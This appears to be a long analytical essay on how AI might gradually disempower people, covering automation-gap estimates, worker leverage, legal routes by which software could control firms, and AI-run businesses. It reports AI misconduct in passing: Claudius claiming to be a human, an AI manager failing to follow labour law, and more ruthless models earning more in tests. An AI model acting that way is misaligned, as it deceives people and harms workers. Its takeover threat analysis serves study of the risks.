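Results look better when software watches the work. *TanCRAFT* (2026) presents a system that warns people who are assembling something before they make a mistake. They made 0.90 mistakes on average with the warnings and 4.90 with no feedback. Their success rate also rose from 45 to 70 per cent, and they finished faster. With purely reactive feedback, the success rate was only 50 per cent. Continuous feedback produced the fewest mistakes, but people took longer with it and found it more demanding than the well-timed warnings, so constant supervision may not be the most productive kind.

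*Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (2025) reports an even larger effect on people attempting physical tasks for the first time. With AI guidance, 70 per cent succeeded, compared with 28.57 per cent of those with paper instructions and 20 per cent of those with no help. The guided tasks took longer, however. The groups may also have been very small, since two successes in seven attempts would be 28.57 per cent.

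Surgery offers a harder test. AJMC's *How the Human Touch Boosts AI Surgical Training* describes a randomised trial in which 88 medical students practised removing brain tumours on a simulator. One group received feedback only from an AI tutor, another heard the AI's exact words from a human instructor, and a third had a human instructor who used the AI's error signals but tailored the advice to each student. The tailored advice produced better results than the AI tutor alone. The software could evidently detect mistakes, but a person was better at helping students correct them.

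Other studies show how far this technology is from Bricken's overlord. *Omni-Life* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that watch and talk in real time, includes a user who asks for help assembling a toy digger. The AI model commented within the first second, then said nothing while the user put the arm on backwards. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen. In *A Vision-Based Framework for Manual Assembly Verification and Adaptive Operator Assistance* (2026), eight people did one assembly task under a fixed camera and sometimes ignored the system's prompts. The study can't show how obedient a real workforce would be, because an employee might lose her job for ignoring a prompt, while laboratory volunteers lose nothing.

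The trials also reached different conclusions about what guided workers learn. *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* found that people who had first done a task with AI later succeeded on their own 66.67 per cent of the time. *New Workers or New Tasks* (2026), a study of maintenance work, found that augmented reality, which displays instructions over what the worker sees, cut completion times, especially for inexperienced staff. However, the study recommends traditional written instructions for anyone who will later have to work flexibly without the technology.

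Only if guidance teaches people the work would Lowmark's former clerks become electricians who could run the grid without the software.

The trials make it plausible that guidance could double what some beginners achieve at short, well-defined tasks. They don't show the same effect for experienced workers, and none tested whether AI can make a whole firm three times as productive. But an employer may care more about being able to replace experienced workers than about making them better, and the larger gains for beginners help with replacement.

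### When a directed worker stops

Jordan Fisher, in *Liberty by Design*, worries that automation will end people's power to make an institution fail by leaving it. Workers directed by an AI through a headset still have that power, because the work stops if they take the headset off and leave.

How many people have to stop work for a stoppage to have an effect depends on how many their employer can spare or replace. Suppose a depot in Lowmark has 100 drivers, needs 80 to make its deliveries and can find 10 replacements within a day. If 25 drivers walk out, the depot still has 85 and the shops stay full. Deliveries fail only if more than 30 walk out. In general, if a workplace has N workers, needs at least M of them and can find R replacements, a stoppage has an effect only when more than N − M + R people join it.

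AI direction could raise that threshold without robots. Better scheduling reduces M, and headsets that guide former clerks well enough to drive increase R. If the depot came to need only 60 drivers and could find 30 replacements, more than 70 of the 100 would have to stop work.

The trials suggest that R won't rise equally everywhere. Most of the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial failed to complete the long laboratory sequence even with AI help, and repairing a high-voltage line is probably more like that sequence than like building a toy digger. In trades that take years to learn, a few people could still do great damage by stopping work.

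Those people could use their position to demand that humans take back the decisions. Christiano expected that countries that held back AI would rapidly fall behind economically and militarily. If he is right, Lowmark's electricians would be asking their neighbours to accept a poorer and weaker country in return for a say in how it is run.

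## The view that physical leverage is real but temporary

Lowmark's electricians can ask for a say in how the country is run because nobody else can repair the grid. They would lose that advantage if robots could climb pylons and splice cable. A third view accepts that physical workers have leverage over AI-run institutions, but expects it to last only as long as the automation gap. A long gap may give people time to turn their leverage into something more durable, but if the gap is short, robots may replace the electricians before they have agreed on what to demand.

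### Why physical automation would come later

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, the source of the tenfold estimate for AI-directed human labour, gives several reasons to expect physical work to be automated later than office work. Office work produces documents, meeting notes and sometimes screen recordings that AI can learn from, whereas data on how a plumber moves is expensive to collect. Physical tasks are also more varied and involve practical difficulties that software doesn't face.

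Robots also improve more slowly than AI chips and algorithms. Chips double in performance per dollar about every two years, and algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. Davidson and Hadshar guess that robot technology takes between one and four years to double. At these rates, chips and algorithms together would improve about 64-fold over four years, and robots between twofold and 16-fold. The range for robots is wide because there is little evidence. Goldman Sachs estimated that robot costs had recently fallen by 40 per cent a year, after earlier forecasting only 15 to 20 per cent.

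None of this determines how long the gap will last. Cotra told Asterisk that her ten-year forecast for self-sufficient AI assumes companies will automate physical and cognitive work in parallel, as they are already trying to do. If they succeed, the gap could be much shorter than the history of robotics suggests. She also thought that very capable AI might skip today's robots and direct laboratory research towards small, self-replicating, partly biological machines. This is far more speculative, but it would close the gap without humanoid robots.

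The gap consists of two delays. Engineers have to develop robots that can do the work, and manufacturers then have to build enough of them. Most of Forethought's calculations concern the second delay.

### How fast robots could multiply

The most recent doubling of the world's robot population took six years. Using two methods, Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought estimate that it could double in about a year with today's physical technology if abundant AI did the planning and controlled the machines.

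Davidson and Hadshar first cite the US Bureau of Economic Analysis to say that American manufacturing produced $2.6 billion of value in 2022 with $5.4 billion of physical capital. They must mean trillions, since $2.6 billion would be about 0.01 per cent of the American economy, but the ratio is the same. If factories devoted all their output to making more factories and machines, their capital would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think AI management could make this doubling two to four times faster. They leave out labour, which is roughly half the cost of producing physical capital, because they expect the gains from running factories day and night to outweigh this omission.

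Their other method is to calculate how long a robot would take to pay for itself. They imagine humanoids that cost what today's do but can perform every physical task as well as a person. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that never sleeps would do three times as much work, and directing it to work as efficiently as the most productive people would double that, so its work would be worth 40,000 × 3 × 2 = $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months.

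Factory costs make this too optimistic. The $100,000 covers the use of existing factory space, but a robot population that kept doubling would need new factories. If firms normally spread a factory's cost over ten years and the robots have to double in one, that part of the cost rises tenfold. New factories also take one to two years to build, and building them in weeks would cost far more, if it were possible at all.

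Both problems shrink if robots double every two years instead. The factory part of the cost then rises only fivefold, while each robot does $480,000 of work. That would nearly pay for the robot even if the whole $100,000 had been factory cost. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise their estimate to one or two years. They then lower it to about one, because human cognitive labour might account for half the cost of making a robot and AI could do that work cheaply.

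They trust this method less than the first, and at the end of their appendix they give the initial doubling time as "a few years". The one-year figure is therefore quite uncertain.

Even if the number of humanoid robots doubled every year, replacing most physical labour would take years. Suppose the world has 100,000 capable humanoids and needs a billion. That is a 10,000-fold increase, or a little over 13 doublings, which would take 13 years at one doubling a year and 80 years at the pace of the latest doubling. Forethought expects growth to accelerate as robots get cheaper, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. On that assumption, the 13 years would shrink to between two and eight.

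An army needs far fewer robots than an economy. Reaching a million robot soldiers from the same starting point would take only three or four doublings. A government might therefore be able to do without its soldiers years before it could do without its farmers, which would put its ruler in the position of Arendt's man with a push button.

### What a robot would cost

Employers will replace people on this scale only if robots are cheaper. Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, starts with a humanoid that costs $100,000 and works around the clock for three years, which comes to about $3.80 an hour. Maintenance adds about the same amount, electricity adds three cents and running the AI might add $10. The total is close to the $18 an hour that Forethought cites in its report on coups.

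More than half of that is the AI, which Todd expects to become about three times more efficient each year. At that rate, the $10 would fall to just over one cent in six years. He assumes that hardware costs drop by 20 per cent each time production doubles, as they did for solar power. Ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase in production, would then cut the price of a robot to about $10,000. Hardware and maintenance would together cost around 80 cents an hour, bringing the total below $1.

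Todd thinks converted car factories could make about a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, each weighing about 1,500 kilograms. A robot weighs about 80 kilograms, so the industry would have enough capacity even if conversion wasted half of it. If car factories couldn't be used, though, production that doubled every year would take 17 years to grow from 10,000 robots a year to a billion.

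A reader of Todd's newsletter objected that scaling up robot production would take 20 years. He argued that robots need the fine tolerances of surgical machines, not those of cars, and that the supply of parts delays production more often than final assembly does. If he is right, manufacturing alone could cause a long delay after engineers build a working robot. Todd's figures also assume that robots can substitute for people, but Todd wrote in early 2025 that they barely had the dexterity of a toddler.

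### Robots in late 2026

Most robots now doing physical work are designed for particular jobs. The International Federation of Robotics, or IFR (2026), counted 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier, and more than 600,000 new installations. At that rate, the total would double in eight years. Shipments of professional service robots grew by 24 per cent to almost 250,000, including 117,000 for transport and logistics.

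China installs 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). The United States installed 38,000 in 2025 (IFR, *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth*, 2026), about 6 per cent of the world total. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss why authoritarian states might have an advantage in expanding physical industry. If they do, the gap could close first in countries where people have few other ways to influence their government.

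Shipments of humanoid robots are growing much faster, from a tiny base. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts them at more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), using Counterpoint's data, gives more than 38,000 for the first nine months. The counts are uncertain, and ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists first-half estimates ranging from 19,100 worldwide to over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone.

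Most of these humanoids don't seem to be replacing manual workers. In Counterpoint's breakdown, over 60 per cent went to entertainment, research and producing training data, and another 19 per cent to serving or guiding visitors. About 4,000 robots went to manufacturing (13 per cent) and warehousing (5 per cent).

TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* reports that a rival firm, Smart Analytics Global, puts industrial and commercial uses above 70 per cent. The two firms may define their categories differently, since a robot that greets customers in a shop could count as commercial. In any case, Vedomosti reports that use in factories and warehouses is still mostly experimental.

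Forecasts imply a fairly long gap. The market research firm IDC (2026) expects shipments to grow from about 18,000 in 2025 to 510,000 in 2030. That would still be only about 0.05% of Todd's billion a year.

Robots also have to work without someone standing by to step in when they fail. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* explains that a factory running at 99 per cent reliability loses about five hours a month, and that stopping a production line can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute. Many industrial customers therefore want 99.99 per cent, which would cut the loss to about three minutes a month. Agility, which makes a humanoid called Digit, says it has reached this level in some specific applications, but not in general-purpose work.

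How close general-purpose robots are depends largely on the AI models that control them. Counterpoint Research describes new models that both choose a robot's movements and predict their results, and says this helps robots handle tasks for which they have few or no examples. This is an industry analyst's description of a trend and includes no success rates. Cotra mentioned Google DeepMind videos of robots coping with slight disturbances, and told Asterisk that she would lengthen her forecast if such technology stagnated over the next couple of years.

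Driverless taxis are further along. Lee told Asterisk that Waymo's technology basically works, but that the company will need years to expand before most taxis are driverless. Rodney Brooks pointed out in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that self-driving services still relied on people. At the time, Tesla's robotaxis carried a safety operator in the front passenger seat, and people monitored the other services' cars remotely and occasionally sent them instructions. All these people could refuse to work, but a company may need far fewer remote monitors than it once needed drivers. A few driverless lorries have carried freight in Texas since 2025, though human drivers still move nearly all road freight.

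Militaries have taken uncrewed machines further in some respects. Both armies in Ukraine use enormous numbers of small drones, and Ukrainian units use uncrewed ground vehicles to carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade reported an assault near Kharkiv that used ground vehicles and drones but no infantry. But people operated those machines remotely, and others had to arm, charge and repair them.

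Remote operation moves soldiers away from the fighting, but they are still needed. A drone pilot can refuse to fire, just as a rifleman can. However, a government that fears refusal could choose its pilots more carefully than a whole infantry. Software that steers a drone towards its target would also reduce what the government needs from each pilot.

### Reasons to expect a long gap

Brooks, whose companies developed the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, thinks it is "pure fantasy" to expect humanoids to match human manual workers within decades. His main argument is about touch. Companies such as Tesla and Figure hope that robots will learn to use their hands by watching videos of people, much as language models learned from text. Brooks replies that earlier successes in machine learning depended on well-chosen data. Speech recognition, for example, built on decades of work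 by telephone engineers, who had identified which parts of a sound people need to understand it. Nobody has yet developed a comparable way to record, store and replay touch.

He illustrates the importance of touch with an experiment from a Swedish laboratory. A woman picked a match out of a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers anaesthetised her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch, and a video of a hand doesn't capture what they detect.

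Brooks also considers full-sized walking robots dangerous to be near. They stay upright by pumping energy into their legs, and that energy can injure anyone nearby if the robot falls. A robot twice as tall needs about eight times as much energy. He expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. He later predicted that the dexterity of robots in real use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036".

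This is good evidence against humanoids soon being able to do any job, but weaker evidence that most physical jobs are safe. Brooks sells wheeled warehouse robots, and he expects many specialised machines within 15 years that people will still call humanoids. The woman with numb fingertips did eventually light the match. If a robot cost $1 an hour and took four times as long as a person, work that takes a person an hour would cost only $4. When a reader suggested that slow robots could be useful, Brooks answered that speed didn't matter, because current methods won't teach robots these tasks at all.

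Lee, though also a sceptic, told Asterisk that cheap and reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if people redesigned other machines to suit them, perhaps with bigger knobs. He expects a long gap mainly because he thinks that, for most jobs, a simple robot that does 90 per cent of the task and a person who does the rest are cheaper than a humanoid. Even after someone builds a prototype with all the abilities of a human body, he thinks it could take 10 to 20 years to put 100 million to a billion affordable, repairable robots to work.

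Union researchers also distinguish physical automation from advances in software. Dan Reynolds of the Communications Workers of America told Politico that physical automation was a separate "mountain to climb", as reported by Futurism (2026). A spokesman for the Teamsters, who represent many American truck drivers, said the union had heard for at least 15 years that driverless trucks were a year away. But David White of the machinists' union said robotics was moving too quickly for unions to plan. Both could be right, since technology that arrives late can still spread faster than a union can respond.

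### Two years or twenty

Suppose robots that can do most of Lowmark's physical work become plentiful two years after AI takes over its office work. In the meantime, drivers, electricians and soldiers could still win concessions that the government can grant quickly, such as payments to former clerks or a promise not to buy robot police. But the government could break that promise in the third year, once it no longer feared these workers. Ministers who knew the robots were coming might stall until they arrived. A school leaver who began training as an electrician when AI took over the office work might not have qualified by then.

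With twenty years, people could go beyond extracting promises and use their leverage to decide who would control the robots before any were built. Lowmark might give its citizens shares in the companies that make the robots, require human crews for weapons and train people to run the ministries by hand. It would also have several elections in which to correct mistakes. Norway's sharing of its oil wealth is a precedent for such commitments.

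But a long gap also gives people more time to lose their skills. Suppose Lowmark's former planners, judges and engineers are spread evenly across 40-year careers, and nobody trains to replace them. After two years, 95 per cent of them would still be of working age. After twenty years, only half would be, and they wouldn't have practised in all that time. If nobody could run the country without the software by then, people would in effect have lost control permanently, even though robots had not yet replaced most physical workers.

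"For good" may be too strong, because people ran tax offices and railways long before AI and could learn to do so again from old manuals, retired staff or the AI itself. Relearning would be harder in systems that AI had redesigned around its own abilities, such as a power grid that needs thousands of adjustments a second. Lee's guess that restarting chip factories without their experts might take decades gives some idea of the worst case. Dependence is probably reversible in many institutions if people have years to prepare and can accept worse service, but a country in the middle of a strike doesn't have years and has little patience for worse service.

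One remedy is to keep people practising. Speaking to CBS News, Margaret Mitchell recommended "strategic friction", which means requiring human involvement at set points even when a system could run without it. Lowmark could have human dispatchers schedule the trains one week in every month. Trains would run late that week, and rail companies would press the government to drop the rule. The best time to introduce the rule would be early in the gap, while enough people still knew the work, so a twenty-year gap would help people much less if they waited fifteen years to act.

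Governments can also lengthen the gap. The United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoid robots in July 2026, as An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* reports. The ban was for national security and cybersecurity, not to protect workers' leverage, and the same concerns could lead the government to subsidise American robots instead. Still, the ban shows that how soon robots replace people depends on policy as well as on the robots' price and ability.

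### Where the three views part

People who hold the three views could agree on all the robot counts and still disagree about whether disempowerment requires robots. They part on seven points:

1. Whether money, contracts and legal authority can stand in for physical capability.
2. Whether cognitive automation strengthens physical workers, by making them the scarce part of the economy, or weakens them, by sending former office workers into their trades.
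3. Whether doing essential work has given people power in the past, or only a reason for others to control them closely.
4. Whether a small group at a port, power station or other chokepoint could still stop a country once software was planning around them.
5. Whether soldiers and police would obey orders that AI had prepared and a human commander had signed.
6. Whether workers would notice that they were losing control, agree that it mattered and act together in time.
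7. How long the automation gap will last, and whether people could still run their institutions at the end of it. If capable robots never came and people kept their skills, leverage would not be temporary. If people became unable to manage without AI within a few years, control of decisions would have been enough, whenever the robots arrived.

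## Whether money, contracts and legal authority can stand in for physical capability

Control of decisions is enough for disempowerment only if AI can get people to carry out its decisions through pay, contracts and courts, as a distant chief executive does. How far AI could get this way depends on how much of this works without someone willing to use force.

### From an order to a bailiff

Suppose that a company called Northgate lets AI run its warehouses. The AI decides to open one depot on Sundays and sends the 100 workers there new shifts.

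The software starts by offering money. It has access to Northgate's bank account, so it can promise double pay for Sundays and transfer the money without asking anyone. Workers with savings or another job can turn the offer down. The software then offers more or advertises for someone else.

The depot workers have also signed contracts with Northgate, which may oblige them to accept new shifts. The software only acts for the company. A worker who stays home on Sunday may have broken her contract, but so far nothing has happened to her.

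Software that supervises workers can check door-pass records to see who stayed at home. It can then send the absentees a warning, withhold a bonus or give them worse shifts, but these measures don't move the boxes that the absentees would have moved.

Dismissal doesn't require force either, if the worker leaves without resisting. The software stops her pay, cancels her pass and offers her shifts to someone else. But if she and her colleagues sit down in the loading bays, cancelling their passes won't get them out, and Northgate needs people to remove them.

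Northgate can then sue. In Lowmark, AI prepares the case and drafts the judgment, and a human judge signs it. If she refuses, Northgate can appeal to another judge, so a refusal only delays Northgate unless most judges refuse.

British and American courts generally won't order employees to do their jobs, because that would come too close to forced labour, but they can order people to pay damages or leave a building. If the workers don't pay, the court can take the money from their bank accounts or future wages, and in Lowmark software handles both. A bailiff has to come to remove workers who refuse to leave.

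The bailiff may refuse, and so may the police who come after him. Even if they obey and clear the depot, the goods are still on the shelves, and Northgate still has to find people willing to take the job. Legal force therefore works much better against ten workers whom the company can replace than against a hundred whom it can't.

Software can apply most of this pressure by changing records, such as a bank balance, a rota or a list of valid passes. It needs someone to act physically only when people refuse to give up a place or an object. A family with a paid-off house and a large stock of food could hold out for months, but few warehouse workers are in that position.

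### The person at the end of the chain

Someone who thinks disempowerment requires robots can answer that the records matter only because people such as bailiffs enforce them. Money buys food partly because the police stop people who take food without paying. If nobody would enforce Northgate's property rights, the workers could ignore their dismissal, keep the depot and sell what was in it. Hume's remark that rulers have only opinion to support them also applies to companies.

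Legal authority ultimately depends on physical enforcement, but few disputes get that far. Most people pay their fines, and leave when they lose their jobs, without being forced to. They may do so out of habit, because they accept the rules, or because they expect to be forced if they refuse. AI that takes over a company's decisions inherits this compliance, since its orders are still issued in the company's name.

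Courts can issue more orders than their bailiffs could enforce, as long as enough people comply without a visit. Suppose Lowmark's courts issue 200,000 orders a year, and its 2,000 bailiffs can enforce 50 each, or 100,000 in all. If 95 per cent of orders are obeyed without a visit, the bailiffs have 10,000 left to enforce, a tenth of what they can manage. In general, if the courts issue N orders a year, a share c are obeyed without a visit and the bailiffs can enforce K, the bailiffs can keep up only if N(1 − c) is no greater than K.

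In Lowmark, that means compliance could fall to 50 per cent before the bailiffs fell behind. Below that level, some people could safely ignore the courts. Others would notice and do the same, which would leave the bailiffs further behind. A few enforcers can therefore control a large population while refusals are rare, but widespread refusal can overwhelm them quite suddenly.

The slow pace of gradual disempowerment makes such a collapse less likely. After a coup, a bailiff might ask whether the new government had any right to give him orders. In Lowmark he receives a valid order with a judge's signature, like thousands he has carried out before, and he can't tell how much of it the judge read. Soldiers and police may be in a similar position, though the orders they receive can be much harder to carry out.

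Money and law can replace physical capability in ordinary disputes, when most people comply and a company can find other workers, but they work poorly when many people refuse at once.

### What the law allows

Northgate can hire and sue because it is a company, which the law treats as a person. Its software is not a legal person, so it can't own property, make a contract in its own name or be sued.

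AI can still act for someone who has these rights. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, explains that a user can give an AI agent a payment card or a log-in, and the agent can then find, message and pay workers on a hiring website. Through them, it gains physical abilities such as driving, carrying and checking whether food smells bad. Krook contrasts this with earlier research, which assumed that AI couldn't do physical tasks or would need advanced robots for them.

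A human or a company has to own the account an AI pays from. The AI acts on someone else's behalf, as an estate agent does when letting a flat, but nobody can sue the AI if it exceeds its instructions.

Two American law professors have argued that a company might be able to keep operating after the humans leave it. In the mid-2010s, Shawn Bayern described how someone could arrange this with a limited liability company, a type of firm whose owners are called members. The founder writes an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a certain program decides, and then withdraws. The company still exists and can own property, make contracts and sue, but it has no members and the program controls it.

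A model law that several states have adopted dissolves a company after 90 days without members. Bayern thought founders could avoid this, for instance by having two such companies own each other. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki argued that software could also come to control other types of business, and that governments competing to register companies would struggle to prevent it.

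These arguments depend on reading statutes in a way their drafters probably never considered, and a court that disliked the result could read them differently. A company without members would also have trouble opening a bank account, since banks usually ask first which people own and control the business.

Gradual disempowerment can happen even if Northgate's shareholders stay. If they never overrule the software, the depot runs just as it would if they had left. But they can still change their minds, at least while they understand the business well enough to run it another way.

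Several American states have tried to rule out AI personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine legislatures that have introduced or passed bills against recognising AI as conscious, as a legal person or as having moral status. Idaho passed such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved a bill of this kind by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026.

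Tennessee may also have excluded AI from legal personhood. AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed such a law, but The Regulatory Review still listed the state's bill as pending in June.

Some of these bills have little to do with AI. Washington's bill followed a local vote to give a river legal rights, and it would deny legal status to AI along with weather and atmospheric gases. Elsewhere, lawmakers worry that if an AI counted as a person, companies could escape responsibility by blaming it, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood*.

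For Northgate, the wording of the bills matters more than the motives behind them. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* would define "person" to exclude any AI system. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would prohibit AI from obtaining legal personhood. According to the blog Awesome Capital (2026), Ohio's bill would also bar AI from serving as a company officer or director and make human owners, developers and deployers liable for any harm the AI causes.

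A law that only denies AI legal personhood wouldn't affect Northgate, because the company is already a legal person and its software doesn't need to be one. The law might not affect Bayern's company for the same reason. A ban on AI directors would be a bigger obstacle, but Northgate could comply by appointing a human director who signed whatever the software prepared.

Liability might do more to keep people involved. A director who is personally liable for the software's mistakes has a reason to read what she signs, though she might instead buy insurance and keep signing without reading.

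### People hired through RentAHuman

RentAHuman, a website that opened to the public in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise tasks for people to do. Krook quotes a post asking someone to stand outside a club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold Pepsi for a man called David, whom it called "my human".

In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 tasks publicly visible on 20 February 2026. People or programs had posted 99 of these (32.7 per cent) through connections designed for software, 47 through one built for AI agents and 52 with a key that lets any program use the site.

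A task posted through a programmatic channel wasn't necessarily chosen by an autonomous AI. A person can use an API key directly or approve everything an agent posts. The figure could also undercount automated posts, because software can use the ordinary website through a browser, which makes its posts look like a person's.

Workers had almost no way to tell whether a poster was human. Of the 303 tasks, 300 carried a label describing the poster as human, including all 99 that came through programmatic channels. This also makes organising harder, since people can't easily bargain with an employer they can't identify.

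Median pay was $25 per worker, excluding two joke offers of about $1 million each, and more than a third of tasks paid less than $10. The tasks still attracted 50,953 applications for 12,049 places, or about four per place. Popular tasks raise that average, since one drew 7,815 applications, but the median task still had 29. For simple work, software can therefore find someone else when the first person says no.

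Applications don't show that anyone did the work, however. The site listed 37 tasks as completed, but it recorded no filled places for 35 of them. Applications are also little evidence about physical work, because workers could do 91.7 per cent of the tasks remotely. Hiring someone to click on a web page is much easier than finding a qualified electrician to mend a power line, so a large number of applicants for the first job is little evidence that anyone could fill the second.

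The study also includes a small example of an employer who didn't cooperate. One of the researchers applied for a simple task, did it and sent a screenshot as proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. A worker in that position could in theory sue, but she would first have to find out whom to sue, and hardly anyone would do that for $25. If this is common, workers need the courts at least as much as their AI employers do.

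### Shops with an AI manager

A few experiments have given AI longer-term control of a business. In 2025, Anthropic let a version of its Claude model, named Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius" to expand into the vending business.

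According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, newer models and tools had made the shop profitable by the end of the year, but people could still manipulate it and legal problems remained.

Andon Labs, which installed Anthropic's vending machine, has since put AI in charge of human staff. In April 2026, it opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how the company signed a three-year lease, gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit.

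Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. It also plans their shifts and watches the shop through security cameras. RetailWire reports that Luna tightened the staff handbook's rules on phones after it saw a worker using one during a quiet hour. Felix Johnson answered Luna's job advertisement and took the job, though he told NBC News that he had been wary because the site carried a lot of AI scams.

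However, the staff legally work for Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* reports that the company also helped with permits and would overrule an illegal or unethical decision. It has already intervened several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Co-founder Lukas Petersson says such businesses run without a single human decision-maker (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*), but that is an exaggeration for Andon Market.

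The shop's first dismissal, in August 2026, shows how people and software divided the work. One employee had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) explains that Luna's own handbook called for a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, but Luna had lost track of it. Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the employee was the right fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

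According to Pirate Wires (2026), the AI boss, Luna, opted for a conversation to tell a worker about the dismissal, so a person had to deliver the news. A colleague of the worker told the publication that the job was the easiest he had ever had and called his AI boss "a damn near non-entity".

This is useful evidence that people will accept a job, a work schedule and even a dismissal from software when an ordinary company stands behind it. It is much weaker evidence that they will obey unwelcome orders. Luna forgave lateness and gave time off generously, so its staff had little reason to refuse anything. Nobody refused to leave the premises, and Andon Labs didn't need a bailiff to remove anyone.

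A less lenient manager might earn more. According to etailment, Petersson said that more ruthless models had made higher profits in tests. If firms choose software by how much profit it makes, workers may find later versions harder to tolerate than Luna.

For now, the shop's finances give rivals little reason to copy it. After five months it had just over $60,000 of its $100,000 left. It had taken in about $20,000, roughly what Andon Labs paid Anthropic for the AI. Andon Market hasn't shown that an AI manager can pay for itself, though an experimental shop may be a poor guide to what a supermarket chain could save.

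Labour regulators haven't necessarily been an obstacle. Andon Labs also runs a café in Sweden with an AI manager, and Lichtenberg reports that the café passed an inspection by the country's labour authorities. Inspectors check that workers have safe conditions, and a business can provide those whether a person or an AI writes the rota.

Andon Labs' founders expect automation to happen in the order that Lowmark illustrates. In a blog post quoted by RetailWire, they wrote that because robotics lags behind, it is probable that "managers of blue-collar workers will be automated before the workers". They have a commercial interest in this forecast, but their own shop fits it, since Luna can't stock a shelf or make a sale at the counter without its staff.

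### Managers and ministers

Ordinary firms mostly hand over smaller pieces of a manager's job to software. In 2025, the OECD published a survey of more than 6,000 firms in six countries about algorithmic management, which is software, with or without AI, that takes over some of a manager's work, such as allocating tasks, monitoring staff or rating performance. About 90 per cent of American firms used at least one such tool, compared with 79 per cent in the four European countries and 40 per cent in Japan.

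These figures are a poor measure of how much software decides. A firm counts as a user whether its software records working hours or sets targets, and a human manager may still make every decision about pay and dismissal. The survey does show that American employees already commonly work with software that does part of a supervisor's job. If AI took over more of that job, many of them might notice only more detailed messages.

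Over a quarter of the managers said it was unclear who would be accountable if a tool made a wrong decision. That could become a serious problem in a dispute, because a worker who wants to challenge her rating needs to find someone with both the knowledge and the authority to change it.

Albania has gone furthest in giving AI a public title. In September 2025, its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister responsible for public procurement, the government's purchases from private firms. Diella had started as an assistant that helped people obtain documents on the government's website. Rama said it would gradually take over decisions about tenders and keep them free of corruption.

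The legal change was much smaller. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a human remained accountable for it. Software can compare bids and recommend a winner, but only an official can commit the Albanian state to a contract, and builders then have to lay the road.

The official could refuse to sign, as the judge in Lowmark could. But Diella is meant to remove human favouritism, so an official who overruled it to choose another bidder would appear to be showing favouritism herself. She would have to justify every refusal to sign, but not her signatures.

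## What cognitive automation does to the bargaining position of physical workers

Builders still have to lay the road, whichever bidder Diella recommends. If AI makes planning, design and accounting almost free, builders could gain bargaining power because they are scarce, or lose it because former planners and accountants take up road building. Which happens depends mainly on how easily software can replace physical work and how many office workers change trades.

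### A model with two kinds of work

Suppose that Lowmark produces everything from cognitive work, C, and physical work, P. Its output, Y, is:

Y = [0.5C^r + 0.5P^r]^(1/r)

The number r determines how easily one kind of work can replace the other. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, which here equals 1/(1 − r). If the elasticity is 0.5 and physical work becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to cognitive work, firms reduce the ratio of physical to cognitive work they use by about 0.5 per cent. The two kinds of work are complements when the elasticity is below 1, as when a builder needs both a design and a bricklayer, and substitutes when it is above 1, as when people watch a recorded lesson instead of going to a class.

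At first, C, P and output all equal 1. The physical wage, which is the extra output from one more unit of physical work, starts at 0.50. AI then raises C to 10. With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and the formula simplifies to Y = 2CP/(C + P). The physical wage is 2C²/(C + P)², so it rises to 200/121, or 1.65. The table also shows what happens if displaced office workers double P, and if the elasticity is 2.

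| Elasticity | C | P | Output | Physical wage | Physical share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 1.82 | 1.65 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 2 | 3.33 | 1.39 | 83% |
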